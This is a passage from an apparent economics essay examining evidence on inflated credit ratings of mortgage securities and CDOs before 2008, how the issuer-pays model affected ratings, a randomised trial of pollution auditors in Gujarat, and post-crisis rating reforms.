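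The banks that arranged CDOs also lost heavily on them. The agencies cut 27 of the 30 AAA tranches in Merrill Lynch's 2007 mortgage and other asset-backed CDOs to junk, and by October 2008 Merrill had written off $26.1 billion on such securities and Citigroup $34.1 billion. A bank that knew its CDOs were bad would have had good reason to sell them all. However, this is better evidence about the banks than about the agencies, and a trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit may not mind holding a bond that will fail later.

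### Weaker standards for riskier loans

The agencies' standards loosened while the loans were visibly getting worse, and a bad forecast of house prices does not explain why. Ashcraft and colleagues studied 3,144 deals issued from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90 per cent of the market for securities backed by subprime and Alt-A loans. (Alt-A borrowers had better credit records than subprime borrowers but often gave little proof of their income.) For each deal, they measured the cushion below AAA, the share of the deal that absorbs losses before AAA investors lose anything. It averaged 17.6 per cent in subprime deals and 6.9 per cent in Alt-A deals.

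To judge the size of these cushions without hindsight, they built a simple model that predicted defaults from facts such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. They re-estimated it for every six-month period, using only data from at least three months before the period began. The agencies' own models used all of the simple model's main inputs.

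The predicted default rate rose sharply in 2006 and 2007, but the cushions stayed about the same size. Adjusted for risk, the cushions grew from 2001 to the end of 2004. They then shrank by 13 percentage points in subprime deals and 3 points in Alt-A deals between early 2005 and mid-2007. A Moody's executive told the Senate in 2007 that the company had raised its loss expectations and cushions by about 30 per cent between 2003 and 2006. The data show a similar rise, but it had stopped by 2005, just before the loans became much riskier.

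Slower growth in house prices accounts for about half of the decline in the risk-adjusted cushion. An agency might defend that half by arguing that ratings should not depend on short-term swings in prices. Most of the rest comes from other signs of rising mortgage risk, which are harder to dismiss. The agencies may simply have been slow to react, since few of the loans made from 2003 to 2005 defaulted early. But the decline also coincided with the peak of the market, when arrangers issued around 250 deals a quarter. The models of Bolton, Mathis and Bar-Isaac and their co-authors would predict that timing, but it is less clear whether these models can explain why standards became stricter before 2005.

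Frank Raiter, who had run S&P's mortgage ratings, told a Senate panel in 2010 that S&P had a better model. The new model used more loans and more recent default histories, but S&P repeatedly delayed it in 2004 and 2005 and never fully adopted it. Raiter thought it would have made deals with the worst loans uneconomic. If he was right, S&P's error was partly a choice, even if each analyst applied the old model faithfully.

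He, Qian and Strahan found that large issuers of mortgage securities got unduly favourable ratings, especially in booms. Honest forecasting errors should have favoured small issuers just as much. But Ashcraft and colleagues point out that an early version of this research could not control for the loans behind each security or the structure of the deal.

Ashcraft and colleagues also found that the ratings contained real information. Deals with riskier loans generally had larger cushions, as they should. But deals with many low-documentation loans, where the lender relied on the borrower's own account of income and assets, did consistently worse than their ratings implied throughout the period, even among early deals that the crisis barely affected. This looks more like a long-standing oversight than a concession made during the boom, though anyone who knew about it could exploit it.

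### Designing deals to fit the model

The rating agencies gave arrangers free access to rating software such as S&P's CDO Evaluator, Moody's CDOROM and Fitch's VECTOR, so arrangers could predict a deal's rating before they asked for one. According to the CDO Evaluator manual, which Benmelech and Dlugosz cite, the program calculated what proportion of the assets to add or remove to provide "just enough support at a given rating level". If a deal had more backing than its rating required, the program reported "excess collateral".

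A model that is right on average can become badly biased once people design products to fit it. Suppose fully documented loans lose 5 per cent on average and undocumented ones lose 10 per cent, and past pools contained four documented loans for every undocumented one. A model that leaves out documentation will predict a loss of 6 per cent for any pool, which is correct for a typical past pool. But undocumented loans are cheaper to buy, and an arranger who knows how the model works can fill a pool with them. The model will still predict a loss of 6 per cent when the true figure is 10. The agencies' actual models did include documentation, but the results of Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that the ratings did not reflect it enough.

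An arranger can exploit the model without knowing where its mistakes are. An arranger who tries many possible portfolios and chooses the one with the best result will tend to pick one that the model overrates. If 1,000 portfolios are equally good and the model's errors are independent, the best result will on average be 3.2 standard deviations too favourable. Ratings shopping has the same statistical effect, but here all the ratings come from one agency's program. This can happen even if the agency is honest, and a rule that made arrangers disclose every preliminary rating would not cover the trials they ran on their own computers.

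Benmelech and Dlugosz found signs that arrangers used a shared model to design CDOs backed by company loans. The loans had an average rating of around B, well into junk, yet more than 70 per cent of the CDOs by value was rated AAA. The roughly 4,000 tranches they studied all seemed to follow the same design. A shared model explains both why arrangers divided their deals in the same way and why the loans in them were so similar. Market convention could also explain the first, but less easily the second. Any mistake in a shared model would affect every deal built with it, so an investor who held 50 CDOs might be hardly better protected than one who held a single CDO.

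Keeping the software secret would have made it harder to exploit, but also harder for outsiders to criticise. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) argue for more openness about models and their inputs because they found that the ratings were worse than those the models implied.

### AAA tranches larger than the model allowed

Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three main agencies, which they do not name, on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. This let them compare the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share that its model supported.

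The agency used a model to simulate losses on the CDO's assets many times and find a level that losses would almost never exceed. Fitch's published standard for a seven-year AAA rating, for example, allowed no more than a 0.08 per cent chance of exceeding it. If the loss level was 30 per cent, the bottom 30 per cent of the CDO had to absorb losses, and at most 70 per cent could be rated AAA.

On average, the rating agency's model supported AAA ratings for 63.4 per cent of a CDO, but the agency gave them to 75.5 per cent. Griffin and Tang call this difference the adjustment, and it averaged 12.1 percentage points. It was positive for 84 per cent of the CDOs and largest where the model supported the smallest AAA share. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model supported 42.6 per cent and the agency rated 69.4 per cent AAA. In the fifth with the highest results, the average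 adjustment was close to zero. Adjustments were smallest in 2003 and 2004 and had reached 18.2 points by 2007.

If analysts had made these adjustments for the innocent reason that they thought the model was unreliable, they would have moved extreme results towards the usual size, lowering high figures about as much as they raised low ones. CDOs with larger adjustments were also downgraded more severely by July 2009, even after Griffin and Tang allowed for the type of CDO and the year of issue.

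In their documents, the agencies gave other reasons for departing from a model, such as an experienced manager, insurance or extra collateral. These explained almost none of the adjustment, and CDOs with more extra collateral received smaller adjustments. Griffin and Tang admit they may have missed another factor. The agency also had more detailed information about the assets than the researchers had, but that matters less here because the comparison uses the agency's own model results.

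In the 2012 version of their study, Griffin and Tang also found that 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the agency's published standard for AA. Most new CDOs after that date met the AAA standard, but the agency continued to judge the older ones by the looser standard. For ratings of BBB and below, the agency used a stricter standard than the one it had published, but those ratings covered only about 5 per cent of the rated debt. The looser AAA standard increased the AAA share of a typical CDO by about 2.7 percentage points.

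Without the adjustments and under the published standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average. Griffin and Tang estimate that this would have made them worth about 20 per cent, or $86 billion, less in total. The estimate is rough because it relies on their simplified version of the agency's model and on yields from a time when far fewer BBB securities were on sale.

An agency that publishes one standard and uses a weaker one is inflating its ratings in the sense used here, whatever its analysts believe about the bonds. In a second study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two departments with different financial incentives at one agency. They found that the department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored them afterwards. Changes in the assets, long gaps between the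 two departments' reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference. CDOs with more favourable initial assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later. If the ratings department had followed the monitoring department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's main test.

But inflation of this kind fits poorly with which CDOs failed. The 2009 study gives the following figures for each type.

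| Assets in the CDO | CDOs in the sample | Share rated AAA | Average adjustment, in points | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 393 | 72.6% | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Company bonds | 96 | 72.8% | 10.4 | 24.0% |
| Other CDOs | 54 | 71.5% | 14.7 | 63.0% |
| Mortgage and other asset-backed securities | 373 | 79.8% | 8.1 | 78.6% |

The agency departed least from its model for the CDOs that held mainly mortgage securities, and those CDOs performed worst. Among CDOs of the same type, larger adjustments predicted worse performance, but the differences between types must have another cause. Most likely, the model was much too favourable to mortgage securities. It started from the ratings of the mortgage tranches in the CDO, and Ashcraft and colleagues had found that standards for those ratings were slipping. An analyst could therefore follow the model exactly and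 still give a CDO an inflated rating, because the tranche ratings were already inflated.

### False information about the loans

The agencies may also have been deceived. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) found that sellers of mortgage securities had given false information about the borrower's equity in the home for 7 to 14 per cent of loans. These loans defaulted 70 per cent more often than similar loans with accurate information. The problem affected securities from every reputable intermediary in the study, and it probably arose late in the chain between lender and investor.

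An earlier version of this research compared what investors were told about each loan with a credit bureau's records. If the bureau listed a different address for the borrower, for example, the home was probably an investment property, and loans on those were more likely to default. About 7 per cent of loans on investment properties appeared in the sellers' records as loans to people who lived in the home. Sellers also failed to report second mortgages on the same house.

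These falsehoods were common, but the Atlanta Fed economists argue that they were too small to have caused the crisis. Take the highest published figures, with 14 per cent of loans misreported and defaulting 1.7 times as often as the rest. An analyst who believed every record would expect a default rate of 1, while the true rate would be

> 0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × 1.7 = 1.10

A forecast of 8 per cent would then become 8.8 per cent. Even if a third of loans had been misreported and had defaulted three times as often, it would have risen only to about 13 per cent. The actual default rate on subprime loans made in 2006 was about 40 percentage points higher than expected.

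The economists add that analysts estimated default rates from earlier loans, some of which had also been misreported. If the rate of misreporting stayed the same, the estimates already accounted for it. The economists found that the rate differed little between 2005, 2006 and 2007, although the study's summary had described the problem as getting worse.

This argument covers only falsehoods that the researchers could check. Credit bureau records do not show whether a borrower exaggerated his income, and low-documentation loans gave borrowers an obvious chance to do so. The average also hides large differences between securities. Piskorski and colleagues report that investors in securities with misreported loans suffered severe losses. A modest increase in defaults can wipe out a thin tranche even if it hardly affects the pool as a whole.

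False data does not entirely excuse the agencies either. Arturo Cifuentes, a former Moody's executive, told the same Senate panel as Raiter that by 2005 even the mainstream press had published enough evidence of fraud to show that lending standards were deteriorating. The agencies could have asked for larger cushions against losses on loans they could not check. Low-documentation deals performed poorly relative to their ratings, which suggests that the agencies did not ask for enough.

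### Internal documents and settlements

Researchers can tell from statistics that ratings were too high, but not what people at the agencies were thinking. The SEC examined more than two million of the agencies' emails for a report in 2008. In the best-known one, an analyst worried that the model captured less than half of a deal's risk, but added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". S&P's president told Congress that October that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang, who criticized the agencies' methods, agreed that the evidence of misconduct at that point was mostly a few embarrassing emails.

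The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also collected an internal S&P email for its 2010 hearings. The writer admitted that it might be "too much of a stretch" to say that S&P complied with its published methods, because its approach to structured products was "inherently flexible and subjective" while its written criteria were detailed. This fits the gap that Griffin and Tang found between the model and the ratings, but flexibility alone is not wrongdoing, and their data may have come from another agency.

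The subcommittee's final report, in April 2011, called inaccurate AAA ratings a key cause of the financial crisis. It blamed the ratings on inaccurate models, competitive pressure, a shortage of staff and a failure to allow for fraud, lax lending and the housing bubble. It also criticised the agencies for not re-examining existing ratings with their improved models. An agency that fails to do so knows, or could easily find out, that some of its current ratings no longer match its best evidence. Leaving them in place is closer to inflation than to honest error, even if every rating was sincere when first published.

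In February 2015, S&P settled with the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia for $1.375 billion. In an agreed statement of facts, it acknowledged that the effect on its business with issuers had influenced its decisions about testing and introducing updates to its CDO model. It also acknowledged that it kept issuing and confirming good ratings in 2007 when people inside the company knew that many of the underlying loans were in trouble.

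Moody's settled with the department, 21 states and the District of Columbia in January 2017 for almost $864 million. It acknowledged that it had used more lenient standards than its published ones for some securities and had not told the market at large. Neither settlement included a finding that the agency had broken the law, and a company may pay to avoid a trial it could have won. But the statements of facts are valuable evidence because the agencies agreed to them. They support the claim that some ratings were inflated, particularly in 2007, and show that commercial interests affected which model S&P used. They do not show that the agencies expected most of their AAA securities to fail.

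### Where the losses fell

In *Collateral Damage*, Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012) identified 727 CDOs built from asset-backed securities between 1999 and 2007, with a total value of $641 billion. They estimated that write-downs would reach $420 billion, or 65 per cent of that total.

The mortgage securities themselves lost far less. In a 2018 study, Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig examined RMBS without a guarantee from a government-backed agency. According to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, they found total losses of less than $350 billion by December 2013, about 6.5 per cent of the securities' pre-crisis value. *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) quotes the study's finding that AAA securities backed by subprime loans had lost only 0.42 per cent on average, compared with 2.2 per cent for those backed by prime loans, which went to the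 most creditworthy borrowers. Prime deals probably had thinner cushions, as Alt-A deals did.

A loss of 0.42 per cent is still high for AAA. If defaulted securities repaid half their value, this would imply a default rate of 0.84 per cent, close to the ten-year rate for AA in Fitch's figures and more than four times the rate for AAA. But the housing crash was a single event, and the worst in generations, so its losses are weak evidence of how often such securities should be expected to fail. The average also includes older securities that benefited from rising house prices. Investors who sold during the panic did much worse. In October 2009, indices of AAA subprime securities from late 2006 and early 2007 stood at 34 per cent of face value.

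The same loans could produce such different results because tranches take losses in a set order. In the $100 million pool described earlier, a $20 million loss destroys the mezzanine tranche and costs the senior investors nothing. A CDO holding only mezzanine tranches from pools with similar losses would lose everything, including its own AAA tranche. In August 2008, an index of 20 BBB-rated subprime securities was priced at about 5 cents on the dollar, down from as much as 98.

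CDOs also multiplied the losses. Cordell and his co-authors describe how arrangers recycled CDO tranches they could not sell into other CDOs, so one loss could appear in several places. Many CDOs also took on the risk of BBB mortgage securities through credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bond fails. A CDO could sell a swap without owning the bond, and several CDOs could sell swaps on the same bond. Estimated write-downs on CDOs could therefore exceed the total losses on the mortgage securities. Bad lending and false loan data could not have multiplied losses this way without the CDOs, and investors would hardly have bought so many CDOs without the AAA ratings.

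The adjustments made little difference to losses on this scale, as a rough calculation shows. Griffin and Tang's average mortgage CDO had 79.8 per cent rated AAA, leaving a cushion of 20.2 per cent. If such a CDO loses 65 per cent of its value, its AAA investors lose 56 per cent of their money. Without the 8.1-point adjustment, the cushion would have been 28.3 per cent and AAA investors would have lost 51 per cent. The samples are not identical and the averages hide variation between CDOs, but a correction of that size would not have made the AAA tranche safe.

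The ratings of mortgage CDOs failed mainly because the model behind them was badly wrong, although S&P has acknowledged that commercial concerns affected when it updated its own CDO model. The decline in standards for the RMBS tranches that went into the CDOs is harder to call honest, since the agencies had enough information to see that the loans were getting worse. Giving a BBB rating to a tranche with too thin a cushion was a modest mistake on its own. It became a disaster when the agencies rated CDOs using a model that assumed the BBB ratings were correct and that dozens of similar tranches were largely separate risks, and so gave most of the resulting securities AAA ratings.

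## Whether changing who pays changes the verdict

Issuers paid the agencies that rated almost all of the failed mortgage securities, so the crisis cannot show how an investor-paid agency would have rated them. Comparing an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one today does not isolate the effect of payment either, because the two may also differ in methods, staff and standards. Researchers need ratings of the same bonds under both arrangements, and some assurance that nothing else changed at the same time.

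### When S&P began charging issuers

Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, but S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

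Moody's is the benchmark because a recession, or a change in the kinds of companies selling bonds, should have affected both agencies' ratings and not only S&P's. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, as one would expect if the fees caused the rise.

The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. It reduced the yield by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. An investor could hardly have noticed this effect in individual bonds. But these were ordinary corporate bonds, and theories of rating inflation and rating shopping predict larger effects for complex securities.

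A higher rating may be accurate rather than inflated. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) argues that a contract with the issuer should give an agency better access to nonpublic information. Bonsall finds that Moody's and S&P predicted default more accurately and sooner, relative to investor-paid agencies, after they started charging issuers.

But better information alone should not raise ratings on average, since it will reveal bad news about some companies and good news about others. For it to explain the rise, either S&P had been too cautious about what it could not see, or companies with good news were more willing to share it. A closer relationship with issuers could also have given S&P better information and put more pressure on it to be generous. The 1974 switch is therefore good evidence that who pays affects ratings, but weaker evidence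 that having issuers pay makes them less accurate.

Another complication is that the SEC created its category of recognised agencies in June 1975, 11 months after S&P's switch, and tied brokers' capital requirements to those agencies' ratings. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) tested whether this rule made ratings worse. It used only Moody's ratings, because Moody's had changed its payment model five years before the rule. It compared firms that Moody's had rated by the end of May 1975 with firms that received the same rating between July 1975 and December 1978, and followed both groups until the end of 1987. The firms rated after the rule were more likely to default.

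The published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, reports that firms that started at Baa (equivalent to BBB) after the rule were 19 per cent more likely to fall into junk than those that started there before it. When Behr and his co-authors repeated the test with false dates for the rule, they found no similar effect. Default rates rose most among small firms, whose failures would have embarrassed Moody's least. One would expect this if the regulatory licence had made the agency's income depend less on accuracy.

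The SEC rule does not easily explain the result of Jiang and colleagues, because they measured the difference between the two agencies and the rule applied to both. For the same reason, they would have missed anything that made both agencies more lenient. Behr and colleagues conclude from the months between S&P's change in who paid and the SEC rule that the rule mattered more. But they studied Moody's ratings, which S&P's change could have affected only indirectly, so this is not a fair test of whether payment matters.

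### Comparisons with investor-paid agencies

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's, which charges issuers, with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify companies at risk of default. Moody's tries to avoid changing its ratings often, but they lagged even after Cornaggia and Cornaggia allowed for this. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies by risk more accurately.

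Some investors have good reason to want stable ratings. If a fund's rules force it to sell any bond that falls to junk status, a downgrade that the agency reverses three months later costs the fund money needlessly. An agency that reacts quickly will probably make more of these mistaken downgrades.

Researchers have studied Egan-Jones, another investor-paid agency, more often. Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2016), in *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?*, found that its ratings were timelier than those of a recognised issuer-paid agency and treated good and bad news more evenly. They used the SEC's recognition of Egan-Jones to test whether a regulatory licence would make the agency careless. According to Behr and colleagues, the quality of its ratings did not decline. Such a licence may therefore do less harm when investors pay, though this evidence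 comes from only one agency.

More recent evidence is less favourable to Egan-Jones. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but was more likely to reverse a change. Since S&P and Fitch both charge issuers, the differences between them must have another cause. Researchers who compared Egan-Jones only with Fitch might have credited investor payment with an advantage that Egan-Jones does not have over S&P.

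Comparing clients of the same agency avoids some of this difficulty. Duflo and her co-authors, whose trial of pollution auditors appears below, cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by both an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. *Rating Agency Fees* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2023) examines what Texas municipal bond issuers paid Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Issuers that paid more than expected got better ratings, even after the researchers controlled for credit risk and the complexity of the bond. An unusually high fee could still reflect something about the bond that the researchers did not measure, but both results suggest that the amount of money at stake matters as well as who pays it.

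An investor-paid agency can also affect the ratings of its issuer-paid rivals. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, studied S&P's ratings before and after Egan-Jones began covering the same companies. The sample contained 588 firms between 1999 and 2011, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 summary of the same title. Xia estimated each firm's chance of default with a standard financial model and checked how closely S&P's ratings followed it. After Egan-Jones arrived, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in credit risk, and bond and share investors reacted more strongly to its downgrades.

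Egan-Jones may have chosen to cover firms whose ratings were about to become more informative anyway. But S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones gave a lower rating than its own, which suggests it was reacting to criticism rather than simply copying a rival. In the inflation condition, a credible second opinion raises *q*, the chance that investors will discover a generous rating. Fitch's growth made S&P's ratings less informative, probably because Fitch competed for the same issuers' fees.

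In a similar case in China, China Bond Rating arrived in 2010 with a model that combined investor payment with a public utility. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2019) found in *Information asymmetry and credit rating* that the established issuer-paid agencies inflated their ratings less after it arrived.

### Free riding and investors' own interests

The large agencies abandoned investor payment despite its apparent advantages. Part of the usual explanation is that photocopiers let investors get the ratings from each other without buying the agencies' books, as Financial History (2015) describes.

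Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $5,000 to each of 50 investors. Its total value is $250,000, but if only 15 investors subscribe at that price and share the rating with the rest, the agency collects $75,000 and loses $25,000. It could try to keep the rating secret from non-subscribers, but then most investors would go without it.

*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts 2019) models competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies. In the model, investor-paid ratings are more accurate, which puts investors who do not buy them at a disadvantage. These ratings still do not take over the market, partly because of free riding and partly because subscribers have to pay whether or not they buy the bond. Bongaerts finds that society would be better off without investor-paid ratings, since they duplicate work that issuer-paid agencies already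 do. Xia's evidence suggests that they also have a benefit, because even investors who never subscribed to Egan-Jones gained from better ratings at S&P.

Investors also have a stake in ratings, since a bond's owner would rather avoid a downgrade and someone betting against the bond would welcome one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) recounts that the SEC penalised Egan-Jones in January 2013 for material misstatements in its application for recognition. The rating agency had falsely said that it did not know its clients' investment positions. *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) reports an experiment prompted by this case, in which investor-paid ratings were biased towards the clients' positions. The bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors who were likely to scrutinise the rating.

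Investors who must satisfy capital rules may want inflated ratings too, since a high rating lets them hold a risky, high-yielding bond with less capital. Fazeli's *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This fits the theory, but an agency would also upgrade high-yielding bonds if it thought the market was too pessimistic about them.

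Despite these problems, regulators and agencies are still experimenting with having investors pay for ratings. Chinese agencies are piloting this model after several top-rated companies defaulted, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025). The agencies will probably charge for full analyses and give away simplified summaries.

### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

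The strongest evidence on certifiers' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes work with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired, paid and checked.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the regulator. No auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants that reported a payment spent about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.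 Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and her co-authors randomly selected about half of them for a new scheme with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
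3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

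The scheme changed every part of the inflation condition. A plant could no longer choose its auditor, so a lenient report did not win the auditor future work from that plant, which lowered *f*. The re-checks raised *q*. The work was well paid, so auditors had more to lose if the regulator excluded them from it, which raised *L*.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check a sample of plants outside the scheme, so that they could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The first two rows of the table cover airborne particles. "Just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

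| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' compliant readings over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

At plants that hired their own auditor, auditors reported 93 per cent of particle readings as within the limit, but 59 per cent of the re-checks exceeded it. Auditors were inventing readings that would attract little attention. If plants had been aiming to stay just inside the law, the re-checks would have clustered just below the limit, as the auditors' readings did. The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit.

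The result does not seem to be explained by better auditors volunteering for the scheme. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, those from the scheme were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, slightly more than the 15 points they found without that restriction. A stricter version of the test, which also used the re-checks, gave a less certain result because it relied on far fewer readings.

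The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the scheme was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants outside the scheme contributed to the overall difference, and limiting the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

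The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Plants therefore changed their behaviour in response to honest reports only if the regulator was likely to act on them.

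### What made the auditors more honest

The trial cannot show how much of the effect came from changing who paid, because the scheme introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and re-checks together.

Duflo and her co-authors doubt that the parts of the reform would work well alone. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could keep the extra money. If auditors were checked but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still win them business. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not afford to take the measurements.

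The bonus for accuracy is the easiest part to examine separately, because it began only in the second year. Auditors in the scheme already reported higher pollution in the first year, so the other parts had some effect without it. When the bonus began, their readings jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those at the other plants, interrupting a steady decline. This suggests that the bonus made reports even more accurate, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also reassigned auditors to plants at the start of that year, which might explain some of the jump.

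The evidence that the re-checks mattered by themselves is weaker. Outside the scheme, audit firms reported more accurately after one of their clients was re-checked, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

The scheme cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and her co-authors estimate benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution, though they call these numbers far from definitive. The trial lasted only two years, and plants or auditors might eventually have corrupted the people doing the re-checks.

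Bond ratings are much harder to re-check than chimney emissions. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney within days, but nobody can measure a bond's chance of default over the next ten years. A second analyst could still check whether an agency had followed its published method. That would have caught the CDOs that received AAA ratings under an AA standard, but not an error about house prices or correlation that both analysts shared.

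### S&P after the new business disappeared

If the hope of winning new deals kept ratings high, ratings should have fallen quickly once there were no deals to win. Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that they did not. Sales of subprime mortgage bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and then to almost nothing, and sales of CDOs built from them also collapsed. S&P therefore had almost no fees to gain in this market from generous ratings, and it badly needed accurate ones for the sake of its reputation.

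In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS examined 400 subprime bonds and predicted that 292 of them would lose at least some principal. More than 292 eventually did. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, UBS identified 257 bonds that it expected to lose everything, and all of them did. S&P still rated 39 of these investment grade. In February 2009, S&P's forecasts of subprime losses were lower than the forecasts that four banks had published two or three months earlier.

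Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to rate the bonds properly. On this account, issuer payment slowly eroded S&P's skills because the company could earn money for decades without being good at judging credit, and banning issuer payment would not restore those skills.

Lucas worked at UBS until 2008 and had two periods at Moody's, so he is judging S&P, a competitor of Moody's, partly by his former colleagues' forecasts. But the defaults support those forecasts, as do the low market prices of the time. The conclusion about skill is less secure, because agencies prefer stable ratings and S&P may have been reluctant to cut a bond to the bottom of the scale in one step. It may also have feared that rapid downgrades would strengthen investors' claims that the original ratings were careless.

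S&P also seems to have had some of the skills that Lucas says it lacked. Griffin and Tang's 2011 study found that one agency's monitoring department used stricter assumptions than the department that rated new CDOs. Griffin and colleagues identify that agency as S&P.

Lucas also considers whether arrangers might have punished S&P by taking other business away. He finds this implausible, because most arrangers had given up on subprime securities and many investors in other markets insisted on an S&P rating. If he is right, the episode shows that removing the immediate reward for inflating ratings does not quickly make them accurate, but not that the reward was harmless when the bonds were first rated.

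### The reforms that followed

In 2006, before the crash, Congress made it easier for new agencies to gain SEC recognition, and there were ten recognised agencies by 2023. A new agency with no reputation has little to offer an issuer except higher ratings. Lucas cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of about 30,000 ratings, which found that the newer agencies tended to rate structured products more highly than the three large ones did.

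In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three large rating agencies that arrangers would pay an agency for its preliminary review of mortgage securities even if they then chose another agency. The fee was meant to let a strict agency earn something from an arranger who rejected its verdict. But arrangers could avoid paying a strict agency by never asking for its review, and according to Lucas they did. The SEC also required arrangers to share their data with agencies they had not hired, so that those agencies could publish unsolicited ratings. Few if any agencies did so, because nobody paid them for the work.

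The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 went further by making rating agencies easier to sue, requiring federal regulators to stop relying on ratings, and making it possible for a public body to assign agencies to new securities.

Rating agencies had been exempt from the liability that other experts face when an issuer quotes them in the official documents for a bond sale. When the Dodd-Frank Act removed this exemption, the agencies immediately refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities to include ratings in those documents, so the SEC had to stop enforcing that requirement to keep the market open. The Act also made it easier to bring a fraud claim against an agency that had recklessly failed to investigate what it rated.

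Greater legal risk may have made the agencies more cautious without making them more accurate. In a 2015 study of corporate bonds, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the Dodd-Frank Act ratings fell, agencies gave more false warnings of default, and their downgrades gave investors less information. This is a plausible response to a law that punishes an agency for rating a bond too high but not for rating it too low.

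Removing ratings from regulation should reduce the value of the regulatory licence. Lucas reports that American bank rules no longer use ratings, although the Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* describes their removal from federal rules as incomplete. It also argues that the Act discouraged new agencies by making registration more expensive. Whether discouraging them is a loss depends on whom they would have charged. The arrival of another issuer-paid agency seems to have made S&P's ratings worse, but they improved in response to the arrival of an investor-paid one.

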